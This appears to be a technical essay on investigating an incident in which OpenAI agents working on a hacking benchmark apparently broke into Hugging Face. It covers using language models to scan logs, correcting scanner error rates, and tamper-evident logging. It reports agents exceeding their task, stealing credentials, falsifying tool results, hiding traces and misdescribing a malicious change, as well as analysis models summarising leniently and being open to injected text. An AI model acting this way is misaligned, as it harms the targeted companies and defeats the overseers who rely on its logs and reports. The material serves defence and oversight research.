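The agents ran most of the attack from a sandbox on another company's systems, which they had taken over. While shutting them out, Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from that sandbox. According to the company's summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), investigators matched the logged actions to shell commands and benchmark submissions, then compared them with Hugging Face's platform logs.

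The agents had administrator rights on the machine that held those logs, so the platform logs were an important check. The logs also cover only part of what happened. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions tens of thousands of automated actions but only a little over 17,000 recorded events.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed on 27 July with a detailed timeline. The company's accompanying replay gives the exact total as 17,613 actions, grouped into about 6,280 clusters. Grouping cut the number of items to review by nearly two thirds, but that still left far too many to read closely by hand.

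The number of actions in a period was a poor guide to their importance. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts 7,677 actions on 11 July, the busiest day, and 1,135 the day before. At 22:43 on 11 July, the agents used a single stolen credential to gain administrator access to several internal clusters of machines. One use of a credential would hardly show in a chart of that day's activity. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* cites Hugging Face's explanation that thousands of failed attempts had obscured the route that worked.

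Some entries also recorded actions that never took effect. Fortune describes a "dry run" setting, which makes a system simulate an action without carrying it out. An investigator who counted a dry-run request as a real action would overstate the damage.

The agents had encrypted other important content in the logs. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen passwords and keys. Hugging Face found the rest after recovering the encryption key, which the agents had also left in the logs. Anyone who stopped at the first search would have replaced too few credentials.

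Hugging Face used language models to read the action log and, according to its disclosure, "separate genuine impact from decoy activity". The disclosure doesn't define a decoy or explain how the models recognised one, so outsiders can't test the sorting itself, though they can assess Hugging Face's checks on the effects. As noze reports, the agents had read one internal database but never written to it, and network traffic records ruled out a bulk transfer. The agents had also gained permission to change source code, but a review found no unauthorised changes, and the published software packages still matched their expected fingerprints.

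These checks are stronger evidence than a model's label on a log entry because they depend on what happened to the data rather than on what an action looked like. Hugging Face concluded that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate to the benchmark. OpenAI reports that the agents also downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. The two statements can both be true because the repositories belonged to the company rather than its customers, but Hugging Face's statement alone does not give a complete list of what the agents took.

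### The alert that did not reach a responder

Hugging Face's monitoring detected the attack while it was in progress. A language model sorted incoming security signals, and the company says that correlating several signals flagged the break-in. But according to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), the system assigned the wrong severity to the result and didn't alert the staff on call, which delayed the response.

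noze gives a different explanation, that nobody had put the signals together during the attack. Hugging Face's own disclosure contradicts this and is the better authority. On its account the detection worked and the failure came afterwards, in deciding whom to wake. The timing can't have helped, because about two thirds of the recovered actions fell on a Saturday and Sunday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

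An alert can also fail after it reaches a responder. On 27 June, a monitoring tool at OpenAI reported a port sweep, a search for services running on other machines. Responders traced it to agents working on ExploitGym and found that they were using the package repository as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, OpenAI found a serious compromise of the repository and blocked the routes it knew about. It resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later, and the new attack began the day after that.

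The June alert was accurate, and the responders correctly identified its source. Because the source was a hacking test, where suspicious activity is normal, the alert looked harmless. For such tests, a detector that flags activity outside the permitted targets is more useful than one that flags hacking.

### Benchmark code that looked like rootkits

The agents tried to solve parts of the benchmark on Hugging Face's own machines and left the benchmark's code scattered across the network. The code was harmless, but it closely resembled *rootkits*, programs that hide intruders and keep them in control of a machine. iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise* reports that responders rebuilt a system from a clean copy whenever they couldn't tell the two apart. They rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure.

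It is less clear how much of that third was due to the confusing code. Rob T. Lee, writing for SANS, a security training organisation, says the code was the reason for the rebuild. iTnews says that the rebuild was part of a standard response and that the code made it take longer. Both rely on Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which Lee helped to write, so they aren't independent accounts. iTnews' version seems more plausible because the agents really had controlled some of those machines, and responders would have had to rebuild them anyway.

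The responders also did not know that the agents were working on ExploitGym. Hugging Face had rebuilt the compromised machines by 16 July, but it did not yet know which model was behind the attack, and OpenAI made contact only on 20 July. With that information, the responders could have compared suspicious files with the benchmark's own. Exact matches would have explained many files, but they would not have shown that the rest of the machine was clean.

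Without that comparison, rebuilding was reasonable, because a needless rebuild takes some hours of work, while a rootkit left in place could let the intruder return. But rebuilding can destroy evidence, so investigators should copy the disk first if they can. Lee argues that rebuilding is better than reconstructing an attack path that may be partly hallucinated. That is sound advice for restoring a service, but investigators can't learn from a clean machine what the intruder took from the old one.

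iTnews reports other by-products in the agents' logs, including thousands of lines of incoherent, hallucinated text, malformed commands, and repetitions of actions that had already succeeded. The post-mortem suggests that parallel copies of the agents had lost track of one another's work. An investigator who counted each repetition as a new break-in would exaggerate the attack. Assuming a single intruder would also make it hard to explain why the intruder kept breaking into places it already controlled.

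The post-mortem advises defenders to discard malformed commands as routine noise but to look closely at hallucinated text, which may point to a fault in the agent's harness. Setting the malformed commands aside may be safer than deleting them, because a broken command can show what an agent was trying to do, and a sudden run of them may mark the point where its tools stopped working. The post-mortem also warns that later agents may not leave the same signs.

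### Does "decoy" imply intent?

A decoy is ordinarily something a person sets up to mislead someone else. Hugging Face used the word on 16 July, when it knew that an autonomous agent system had attacked it but not who was running the system or why. At that stage it was natural to suspect a deliberate distraction.

The evidence published since then suggests otherwise. OpenAI calls its models' actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the evaluation. OpenAI has an interest in that description, but people affected by the actions agree with much of it. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. Lee writes that the agents fabricated evidence "without meaning to". METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to avoid human attention.

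The agents did hide some things on purpose. They encrypted stolen data, and Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reports that they tried to remove traces of their work. Encryption and clean-up conceal what an agent did, but neither shows that it carried out thousands of other actions to distract investigators. A simpler explanation for the failed attempts is that the agents were looking for a way in and most of their ideas didn't work.

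Before calling an action a decoy in the ordinary sense, an investigator would want to find a plan for it in the agent's reasoning. Without such a plan, activity would suggest a decoy if it served no conceivable purpose in the task and repeatedly coincided with the harmful steps. None of the public accounts describes either kind of evidence at Hugging Face. "Irrelevant activity" would have been a safer label, and the investigators would have done the same sorting.

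### Credentials that no task needs

Planted credentials avoid much of the base-rate problem. A defender creates a password or access key that opens nothing of value, leaves it where an intruder would find it, and sets an alarm for any attempt to use it. Since no legitimate task needs the credential, almost any use is suspicious. The service that receives the login attempt records it outside the sandbox, where the agent can't edit the record.

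Lee recommends using such traps liberally, including false accounts, package repositories and clusters of machines. He writes that the agents' early probes at Hugging Face were each too weak to set off an alarm on its own. He also says agents can't easily tell real credentials from planted ones, but gives no figures.

The July attack offers some support. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. It checked that the credentials worked and shared them with other agents on the message board. If one of those credentials had been a trap, the agent's check would have set off the alarm a day before Hugging Face's production systems were first compromised.

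If only 30 of the 100 harmful events in the earlier example involve a planted credential, and accidents such as an automatic security scan set off the planted-credential alarm five times, then 30 of its 35 alerts are real, or 86 per cent. The 5,000 decoys don't set off this alarm unless they also use a planted credential. But it misses the other 70 harmful events, so it can't replace the general detector.

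A planted credential also can't detect an agent that never needs to log in anywhere, such as one that falsifies a test report in its own sandbox. An agent that uses the credential isn't necessarily malicious, since one with vague instructions might try any key it finds in a project folder. The alarm shows that the agent went beyond its task, and the transcript may show why. Using a different credential in each sandbox reveals where a copied one came from.

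The defender needs a list of the false credentials, stored where the agent can't read it. *Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) solved the same problem for passwords by storing several false passwords beside each real one and recording which is real on a separate, more secure machine. Investigators need the list too, because without it they could see an unknown account and a login attempt in the records and easily spend a day looking for a system that never existed.

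## Using language models to read the logs

An alarm can narrow a search to one sandbox or account, but someone still has to read what the agent did there. Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts in METR's investigation were several million tokens long, and a person would need about 50 hours to read one million. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, used language models to search its evaluations for cheating because it found reading every transcript by hand infeasible. Hugging Face gave its log of the July attack to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

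An *analysis agent* is a language model that investigators use to read the logs. Its mistakes can easily end up in the findings, so investigators need to know roughly how often it makes them.

### From a question to a scan

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) combines the practices of several testing organisations, including AISI, CAISI and METR, into one procedure. The procedure starts with a question about something visible in a transcript. "Why did the agent fail?" is too broad, but an investigator can ask whether it failed because a tool was missing and look for "command not found" errors.

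The purpose of the search determines which mistakes matter most. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that deletes a database. Such events are rare, so people can check every reported case by hand, and the search should miss as few real cases as possible. False alarms matter more when the aim is to measure how often something happens.

Next, the investigator reads a sample of transcripts. Dubois and colleagues suggest including long and short runs, runs that ended in errors, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. The investigator also checks at this stage that the logs contain the information needed to answer the question. For example, nobody can tell whether an agent broke its instructions without seeing them in full.

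The investigator then writes a classification rule, which defines each category and gives examples of what does and doesn't belong in it. The rule goes into a *scanner*, an automated way to find a pattern in logs. A scanner can be a simple text search or a prompt that gives a language model a transcript and a question. Language models sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript, so Dubois and colleagues recommend making the scanner cite the lines it relied on.

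In one example of the procedure, researchers examined 400 runs of a cybersecurity benchmark on which a model had scored unexpectedly badly. Some agents had refused the task. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others that were worded differently. The researchers therefore wrote a rule with four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal, and compared a language model's labels with a researcher's. The labelling model's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.998. In the comparison, the researchers also found agents that had given up while claiming that the task was unsolvable, so they added this behaviour to the rule.

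That score is much higher than most investigators should expect, because refusals are fairly easy to recognise. Kirgis and colleagues also recommend testing the final rule on transcripts that weren't used to write it, because a rule adjusted to fit certain examples will look more accurate on those examples than it really is.

After the test, the scanner reads every transcript, and people check transcripts it flagged and a random sample of those it did not. Suppose it flags 100 of 1,300 transcripts. People read 50 of the flagged ones and find 40 real cases, then read 60 of the other 1,200 and find one. Scaling up these results gives an estimated 80 real cases among the flagged transcripts and 20 among the rest, so the scanner found about 80 per cent of the real cases. The estimate of 20 is based on a single transcript, and if the readers had found two missed cases instead of one, the scanner's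 estimated detection rate would have been 67 per cent.

Inspect Scout, an open-source tool from Meridian Labs and AISI, automates much of this work. In its simplest form, a Scout scanner is a yes-or-no question that a language model answers for each transcript. The user can supply the correct answers for a list of transcripts, and Scout compares the scanner's answers with the correct ones. Scout reads transcripts from several systems, including the coding agent Claude Code, and can process thousands in parallel.

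*Transect* (2026) describes scanners for long runs in which an agent delegates work to subagents. One scanner labels each subagent by the type of work it did, but by default it bases the label on the instructions the subagent received. A subagent that was told to survey literature but spent its run debugging would still be labeled as doing a literature survey. An investigator who used these labels to decide what to skip could miss the runs in which a subagent departed from its task.

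### How accurate the scanners are

In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) tested Scout scanners on four kinds of fault that can make a benchmark score misleading. They compared the results with human judgments to measure *sensitivity*, the share of real cases that the scanner flags, and *specificity*, the share of clean transcripts that it passes.

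| Fault | Scanner model | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could find the answer | GPT-5.4 | 70% | 84% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 95% |
| The agent could pass by guessing | GPT-5.4 | 93% | 86% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 94% |
| Unclear answer format | GPT-5.4 | 25% | 97% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 89% |
| Broken tools | GPT-5.4 | 74% | 89% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 92% |

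Both models had the same prompts, so an investigator can't assume that a rule tested with one model will work with another. Some of the figures are also very uncertain. The reviewers confirmed only ten transcripts with broken tools, so GPT-5.4's true sensitivity for that fault could be from 42 to 100 per cent.

Many false alarms occurred because the scanners lacked context. They flagged almost every transcript from CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark, apparently because its tasks require agents to look for information they aren't supposed to have. Investigators of the OpenAI incident would face the same problem, since the agents were assigned to break into software.

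The human judgments are not a perfect standard either. Mohl and colleagues let their reviewers see the scanners' output while labelling the test transcripts, which may have made the reviewers agree with the scanners more often. Dubois and colleagues advise against this practice.

People also disagree with one another. Kirgis and colleagues examined the 50 tasks of τ-Bench Airline, which simulates an airline's customer service, and judged 25 of them faulty. Amazon researchers, reviewing the tasks separately, agreed with them on 41, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 40 and GPT-5 on 36. Sonnet found 24 of the 25 faulty tasks but also flagged 9 sound ones, and GPT-5 found 23 but flagged 12 sound ones. Results like these are good enough for a first pass that people then check, but not for a count that nobody checks.

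Kirgis and colleagues argue that a model can read logs competently even if it is an unreliable agent, because looking for one behaviour in a limited stretch of text is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. This is plausible when the behaviour is a refusal, which usually fits in a few messages. But a falsified tool result may look ordinary unless the reader also sees the agent's preparations for it, which can be much earlier in the transcript. Splitting a long transcript into sections, as Dubois and colleagues recommend, makes each section easier to read but can put the result and the preparations in different sections.

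### What METR's analysis agents got wrong

METR used GPT-5.6 Sol for nearly all of its reading. It ran twelve sweeps over the full set of transcripts, each looking for one type of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or deleting messages. For each section of a transcript, the model listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other analysis agents, often directing subagents, then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, and wrote reports.

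METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is roughly $300 per transcript, although some of the credits went on analysing the message board. OpenAI also had to turn off safeguards against cybersecurity misuse because they had interfered with the analysis. Investigators without the model developer's help may find that a model refuses to read the logs of an attack.

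The most serious known error was that an early sweep for deception detected none of the falsified tool calls. METR came across them while following up that sweep's results, then added a sweep specifically for transcript tampering, which led to the count of 96 but still missed some cases. If METR had stopped after the first sweep, it might have reported that it found no falsified calls.

One analysis agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and METR didn't notice for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts and reported them. A classifier that sorted messages by topic was so poor at separating transcript tampering from attempts to trick the scorer that METR merged the two categories.

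The model's summaries also tended to favour the agents they described. When an agent gave a malicious code change at Hugging Face a harmless description, the first analysis agent to write up the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR had a second analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR found no outright lie in either account, but someone who read only these summaries would have thought the episode much less serious than it was.

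METR's analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as had some of the agents under investigation. METR therefore could not rule out that its analysis agents had deliberately misled it, and it worried that reading about agents helping one another might encourage them to do the same. It noticed no specific case but was not confident it would have noticed one. A model from another developer would have been a useful check, though OpenAI might understandably have refused to send its unredacted transcripts to a competitor.

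METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but could not have covered the material in six days. Even with the models' help, METR didn't have time to read much of the output from several sweeps. The analysis agents had produced well over a thousand pages, often hard to follow and without the most important findings highlighted.

These errors could affect some findings more than others. A person can check a falsified result such as "SPOOFTEST" directly in the transcript. Claims about the agents' usual motives, or how well they worked together, depend much more on which passages the models selected and how they summarised them.

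### Text written by the agent under investigation

The agent writes much of a transcript, including its reasoning, code comments and reports of finished work. A language model that reads this text may accept its claims as true or follow instructions in it. Security researchers call it *prompt injection* when someone places instructions in the text to influence the model.

The influence can also be unintentional. Dubois and colleagues found that their scanner sometimes continued the task in the transcript instead of grading the transcript. METR's charitable summaries may have a similar cause, since METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. Dubois and colleagues also note that models sometimes favour their own output or that of similar models, which is another reason not to rely on a model to investigate itself.

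One defence is to show the scanner less of the transcript. *ScopeJudge* (2026) compares several ways of choosing what to show a model that decides whether to allow a security agent's next action. The narrowest shows the model only the operator's policy and the proposed action, and the broadest includes the whole transcript. Leaving out the results of earlier tool calls removes nearly all the text that an outsider could have planted, but it also removes evidence. An investigator has a harder problem, because the agent wrote the proposed action and may have falsified the results. Scanning the machine's own records separately from the agent's account, and comparing the two sets of labels, would help the investigator see where the account had affected the scanner's answer.

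The prompt can also mark where the transcript begins and ends and state that the model's job is to grade it. If the scanner must quote the lines that support its answer, an ordinary program can check that those lines exist, and a person can judge whether they support the answer. Ordinary programs are also better for tasks that don't require interpretation, such as pairing tool calls with results, because claims or instructions in a log don't change the rules they apply.

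Using several models gives some protection if they make different mistakes. When Mohl and colleagues counted a transcript as flagged if either of their two models flagged it, sensitivity to exposed answers rose to 75 per cent, from 70 per cent for the better model alone, while specificity fell to 80 per cent. These figures come from ordinary benchmark runs, so they don't show how well two models would resist text meant to influence them. Dubois and colleagues report no measurements of how much marking boundaries or requiring quotations helps, and they say that much of the knowledge about log analysis comes from informal experiments. Investigators should use these precautions, but they have little evidence of how much they help.

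### Correcting a count for the scanner's errors

A scanner's count is too low when it misses real cases and too high when it flags clean transcripts. If investigators know both error rates, they can correct for them. The observed share of flagged transcripts has two parts:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

The first part is the real cases that the scanner found, and the second is its false alarms. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) rearranges this equation to give the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a standard correction from 1978:

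true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

METR found falsified tool calls in 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7.4 per cent. It did not publish a sensitivity or specificity for this count, so the ones used here are illustrative. If the scanner had a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 99.5 per cent, the estimated true share would be (0.074 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.995 − 1), or about 8.7 per cent, which is roughly 113 transcripts. The scanner would have correctly flagged about 90 of these and wrongly flagged about six others, for a total of 96.

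Other assumptions give very different answers.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Estimated true share |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 9.2% |
| 80% | 99.5% | 8.7% |
| 80% | 95% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 99.5% | 13.9% |
| 80% | 92% | Below zero |

The last row gives an impossible estimate. A scanner that wrongly flags 8 per cent of clean transcripts should flag more than 7.4 per cent of all transcripts even if there are no real cases, so either the assumed specificity is wrong or the sample is unusual. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such estimates to zero. For METR's count, the first two rows are probably closer to the truth than the third, because METR counted only clear evidence and followed up the sweep's results before settling on 96.

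Investigators estimate both rates from human-labelled transcripts, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. The correction is most useful when they have tested a scanner on a labelled set and want to use that scanner on a much larger set. But *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity sum to little more than 1. In Mohl and colleagues' test, the figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on broken tools were 0.17 and 0.92, so the denominator would be 0.09. An error of one percentage point in the observed share would then move the estimate by about 11 points.

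The formula also assumes that the error rates are the same in both sets, which is doubtful for deliberate tampering. A scanner tested on obvious cases like METR's test markers might find nearly all of them and still miss most careful falsifications. The corrected figure would then estimate how many crude falsifications there were.

### When the scanner finds nothing

If the scanner flags nothing, the formula gives zero or less, whatever the scanner's sensitivity, so an upper bound is more useful. Suppose that a share *p* of an agent's runs contain a falsified result, and that a perfect scanner checks *n* randomly chosen runs. The chance that it finds no falsified results is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians therefore use 3/*n* as a 95 per cent upper bound on *p* when the scanner finds nothing. For 1,300 transcripts, the bound is 0.23 per cent, or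 about one run in 430.

For a scanner that misses some cases, the investigator divides the bound by the scanner's sensitivity. If the scanner is assumed to catch only one case in ten, the bound rises to 2.3 per cent, or 30 cases in 1,300 transcripts. Such a scanner would miss all 30 about 4 per cent of the time.

The same calculation shows how many transcripts to read. Mohl and colleagues wanted to rule out a fault that affects 5 per cent or more of a benchmark's transcripts. Assuming that human readers catch 80 per cent of cases and scanners 50 per cent, they needed people to read about 75 transcripts, or a scanner to read about 120, and find no faults. By this calculation, confirming a specificity of 99.5 per cent would take about 600 clean transcripts without one false alarm.

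These bounds assume that the runs are independent. OpenAI's agents copied methods from one another, so a behaviour could be absent from hundreds of transcripts and then appear in dozens within hours. Transcripts from before the behaviour spread would be poor evidence about later ones.

A scanner's sensitivity is usually the hardest number to obtain, because rare behaviour provides few examples to test on. Mohl and colleagues wanted about 100 confirmed cases, which would mean screening around 1,000 transcripts even if one in ten contained the fault. To get more examples while developing their scanners, they altered tasks to produce known faults. Investigators can also add false entries to copies of transcripts and count how many the scanner finds, although these may be easier to find than the ones agents write.

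A test with known cases can also reveal that a scanner's findings never reach the final count. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), Zhang, Wang and Lei examined their company's own agent, which takes orders for a coffee brand. Its automatic quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but people who read them confirmed 23 defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the language model behind the check wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. These notes had no effect because the check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

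METR's sweeps found no removed transcript entries, but the bound of 0.23 per cent would apply to such removals only if the scanner could detect every successful one. If it detected only 1 per cent of them, the bound would be 23 per cent. If removals left no trace in the transcript, the scanner would detect none, and reading more transcripts would never produce a bound.

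## Logs in which later changes can be detected

An agent may be able to remove a log entry without leaving a trace. To make such removals detectable, developers can use a *tamper-evident* log, in which changing or removing an entry leaves a mathematical inconsistency that an investigator can check for. The log doesn't prevent the change itself. Schneier and Kelsey pointed out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998) that no cryptographic method can prevent an intruder from deleting entries. Preventing deletion requires a medium that nobody can rewrite, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout.

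### A chain of hashes

A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, or hash. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 32 bytes. Any change to the data gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one. In a *hash chain*, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the text of entry *i*, H is the hash function and h₀ is an agreed starting value.

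Suppose a log has three entries, and someone changes the second from "3 tests failed" to "0 tests failed". The hashes in this table are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Text after the change | Hash that fits the changed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Build finished | 3fa1 | Build finished | 3fa1 |
| 2 | 3 tests failed | 9c07 | 0 tests failed | e52b |
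| 3 | Report sent | 71d8 | Report sent | 0a96 |

If the forger changes only the text of the second entry, an examiner who recalculates its hash gets e52b, but the log still contains 9c07. If the forger replaces that hash too, the mismatch moves to the third entry, because its hash, 71d8, was calculated from 9c07. If the forger recalculates every hash from the second entry onwards, the chain is valid again. The calculation needs no secret, so anyone who can write to the whole log can redo it.

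An examiner who has a separate copy of the original log's final hash, 71d8, can detect the forgery because the forged log ends in 0a96. A single 32-byte hash, stored where the forger can't change it, is enough to check every entry up to that point. Without an outside copy, a hash chain can be used to detect accidental damage and careless edits but little else, because an agent with a command line can calculate hashes as easily as the logging software can.

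### Keys that change after every entry

A secret key makes the chain harder to redo. The logging software uses the key to calculate a *message authentication code*, a tag that nobody can produce without the key. But if the software always uses the same key, an intruder who takes over the machine can use the key stored there to produce new tags for the whole log.

Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee addressed this in a 1997 report on *forward integrity*, the property that an intruder who takes over a machine cannot undetectably change entries written earlier. The logging software gives each entry a tag made with a key kᵢ, calculates the next key from that one, and erases the old key:

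1. tᵢ = MAC(kᵢ, hᵢ)
2. kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ)
3. erase kᵢ

A hash function works in only one direction, so an intruder who arrives after entry 100 and finds k₁₀₁ can calculate k₁₀₂ but not k₁₀₀. The investigator keeps a copy of k₁ on another machine and can calculate every key from it.

Schneier and Kelsey built a full logging system on this idea. Each tag covers the latest hash in the chain, so checking one tag also checks all the entries before it. The system also encrypts each entry with a key derived from the tag's key, then erases the encryption key. According to the journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999), an intruder therefore can't read entries logged before the break-in or change them undetected.

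Suppose an intruder takes over the machine just after the software has written entry 100 and erased its key.

| What the intruder does | Can an examiner detect it? |
|---|---|
| Changes or inserts something among entries 1 to 100 | Yes, because a valid tag would need an erased key |
| Removes entries 40 to 50 | Yes, because entry 51 no longer fits the chain |
| Removes entries 91 to 100 and continues the log | Yes, because a new entry 91 would need an erased key |
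| Removes entries 91 to 100 and stops the log | Only if the examiner knows that there should be more |
| Writes false entries from 101 onwards | No |
| Deletes the whole log | Yes, if another machine has a record that the log existed |

If an intruder gets in before the software has erased the key for entry 100, the intruder can also change that entry without being detected.

This method assumes that the logging software is trustworthy until an intruder takes it over. If an agent has administrator rights in its virtual machine from the start and the software runs in the same machine, the agent could read the key before the first entry, so no entry is protected. The method is more useful when the agent starts as an ordinary user and the software runs under an account that the agent can't control. The agent would then have to gain higher privileges before it could change the log, and the protected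 entries would include its attempts to do so. METR found that preparations for falsifying tool calls were visible in the agents' transcripts, and evolving keys would keep an agent from erasing the record of such preparations afterwards.

Valid tags don't show when the takeover happened, because entries written after it have valid tags too. The investigator has to date the takeover from other evidence, and the earlier that date is, the fewer entries the investigator can rely on.

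A snapshot of a sandbox's virtual machine contains the key in use at that moment, so erasing the key inside the machine doesn't erase the copy in the snapshot. If the host restores the snapshot, the software reuses the same keys, which can produce two valid versions of entry 101. The host should give a restored sandbox a new log and a new key.

Whoever holds k₁ can also forge any entry. A company that has both the log and k₁ can check that an agent didn't alter the log, but it can't prove to an outsider that its own staff didn't. Digital signatures avoid this problem because the signer uses a private key and the examiner needs only the matching public key, which can't produce signatures. Signatures take up more space than tags, but Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, reduce the space by combining the signatures on successive entries into one, while still changing the key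 as the log grows.

### Logs built as trees

Checking a single entry in a hash chain is slow. To confirm that entry 500 belongs to a chain with a known final hash, an examiner needs every later entry or its hash. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, solved this with a *Merkle tree*, which combines hashes in pairs.

In a log with four entries, the software hashes each entry, and hashes the first two results together and the last two together. It then hashes the two combined hashes into a single *root*, which depends on all four entries. Whenever the log grows, the software signs and publishes the new root with the number of entries.

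An *inclusion proof* lets an examiner check that a particular entry is in the log without seeing the other entries. To prove that the third of four entries is in the log, the log's operator supplies that entry, the hash of the fourth entry and the combined hash of the first two. The examiner hashes the third entry, combines the result with the hash of the fourth, combines that with the hash of the first two, and compares the result with the published root. If they match, the entry is in the log in exactly that form.

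Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries has 20 levels of pairing, so the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. In Crosby and Wallach's test on a log of 80 million events, a complete proof took about 3,100 bytes. A hash chain would have needed 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes.

A *consistency proof* shows that the log has only grown since an earlier root. Suppose an examiner has the root from when the log had four entries, and the log now has eight. The operator supplies the combined hash of entries five to eight. The examiner hashes it together with the old root and compares the result with the new root. If they match, the first four entries are unchanged. Other log sizes need a few more hashes, but the proof remains short.

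This design requires less trust than evolving keys because it doesn't assume that the operator was ever honest, but someone outside must check the roots. Crosby and Wallach warn that an operator who knows that nobody will check a root can tamper with the entries it covers. An operator could also show one version of the log to one examiner and a different version to another, with valid proofs for both. Examiners therefore have to compare the roots they receive, and at least one of them must be honest.

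Such a log could have helped METR, which relied on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts it received were unredacted. If OpenAI had put its transcript entries into a Merkle tree and sent each day's root to an outside organisation during July, METR could have checked that the files it received matched the ones OpenAI stored at the time. METR could also have used the published number of entries to work out how much material it had not received. These checks would not have revealed the false tool results, which were already false when they were recorded in the transcripts.

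Crosby and Wallach also made the log searchable. The program that submits an entry can label it, for example as important, and the tree carries the labels up to the root. An examiner can then request every entry with a given label and get a proof that the list is complete. The same mechanism lets the operator delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else. In a sandbox, the executor could label every tool call that used the network, so investigators could collect these calls without reading the rest. But if the executor failed to label a call, the list would omit it and the proof would still be valid.

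### How to notice a missing ending

The end of the log holds an intruder's most recent actions and is also the easiest part to remove. If someone cuts the three-entry chain after the second entry, the remaining two entries still form a valid chain. If the entries are numbered, an examiner can see a gap in the middle, but can detect a missing ending only by knowing what the last number should be.

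In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, each log ends with a closing record. Once the software has written that record and erased the final key, nobody can cut the log short and add a valid closing record at an earlier point. A missing closing record is therefore suspicious, but it doesn't prove tampering, because a crash can also leave a log without one.

Regular *checkpoints* narrow down which part of a log is missing. At fixed intervals, the software records the number of the latest entry and its hash, even if nothing has happened since the previous checkpoint. It then sends a copy to a *witness*, a separate machine that stores checkpoints and never replaces them. The copy is small, and the witness doesn't need access to the entries' contents.

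Suppose the witness has a checkpoint from 14:05:00 with entry 480 and its hash. If the log that investigators receive ends at entry 455, they know that at least 25 entries are missing. If it ends at entry 492 and the hash of entry 480 matches, the first 480 entries are complete and unchanged since the checkpoint. But the log could originally have had more than 492 entries, because the checkpoint covers nothing after 14:05:00.

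The interval between checkpoints limits how much can disappear unnoticed. With a checkpoint every minute and a tool call every four seconds, an agent could remove about 15 calls. Schneier and Kelsey advise choosing the interval according to how often the operator expects a takeover. If a fast and reliable connection is always available, they recommend that the machine send out each entry as it is written. Most sandboxes have such a connection to their host, so their developers have little reason to rely on checkpoints alone.

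A witness can also reveal a rollback. In the OpenAI incident, container resets wiped part of some agents' transcripts. If a witness had stored a checkpoint for entry 480 before a reset returned the log to entry 430, the new entry 480 would have a different hash from the old one. Investigators would know that about 50 entries had disappeared, but they would still have to find out what those entries contained and whether the agent had caused the reset.

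Schneier and Kelsey suggest using ordinary machines as witnesses, instead of only trusted servers. The machines record one another's latest hashes, so someone who alters one log has to alter others too. A company that runs thousands of sandboxes could do this cheaply. But it would be a weak defence if the agents in those sandboxes were cooperating, as many of OpenAI's were in July, so at least some witnesses should be machines that no agent uses.

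Timestamps from an outside service help against backdating. The service signs a hash of the log together with the current time, which proves that the log existed by then. Someone who rewrites the log a day later can only get a timestamp with the later date.

### The sealed journal in Linux

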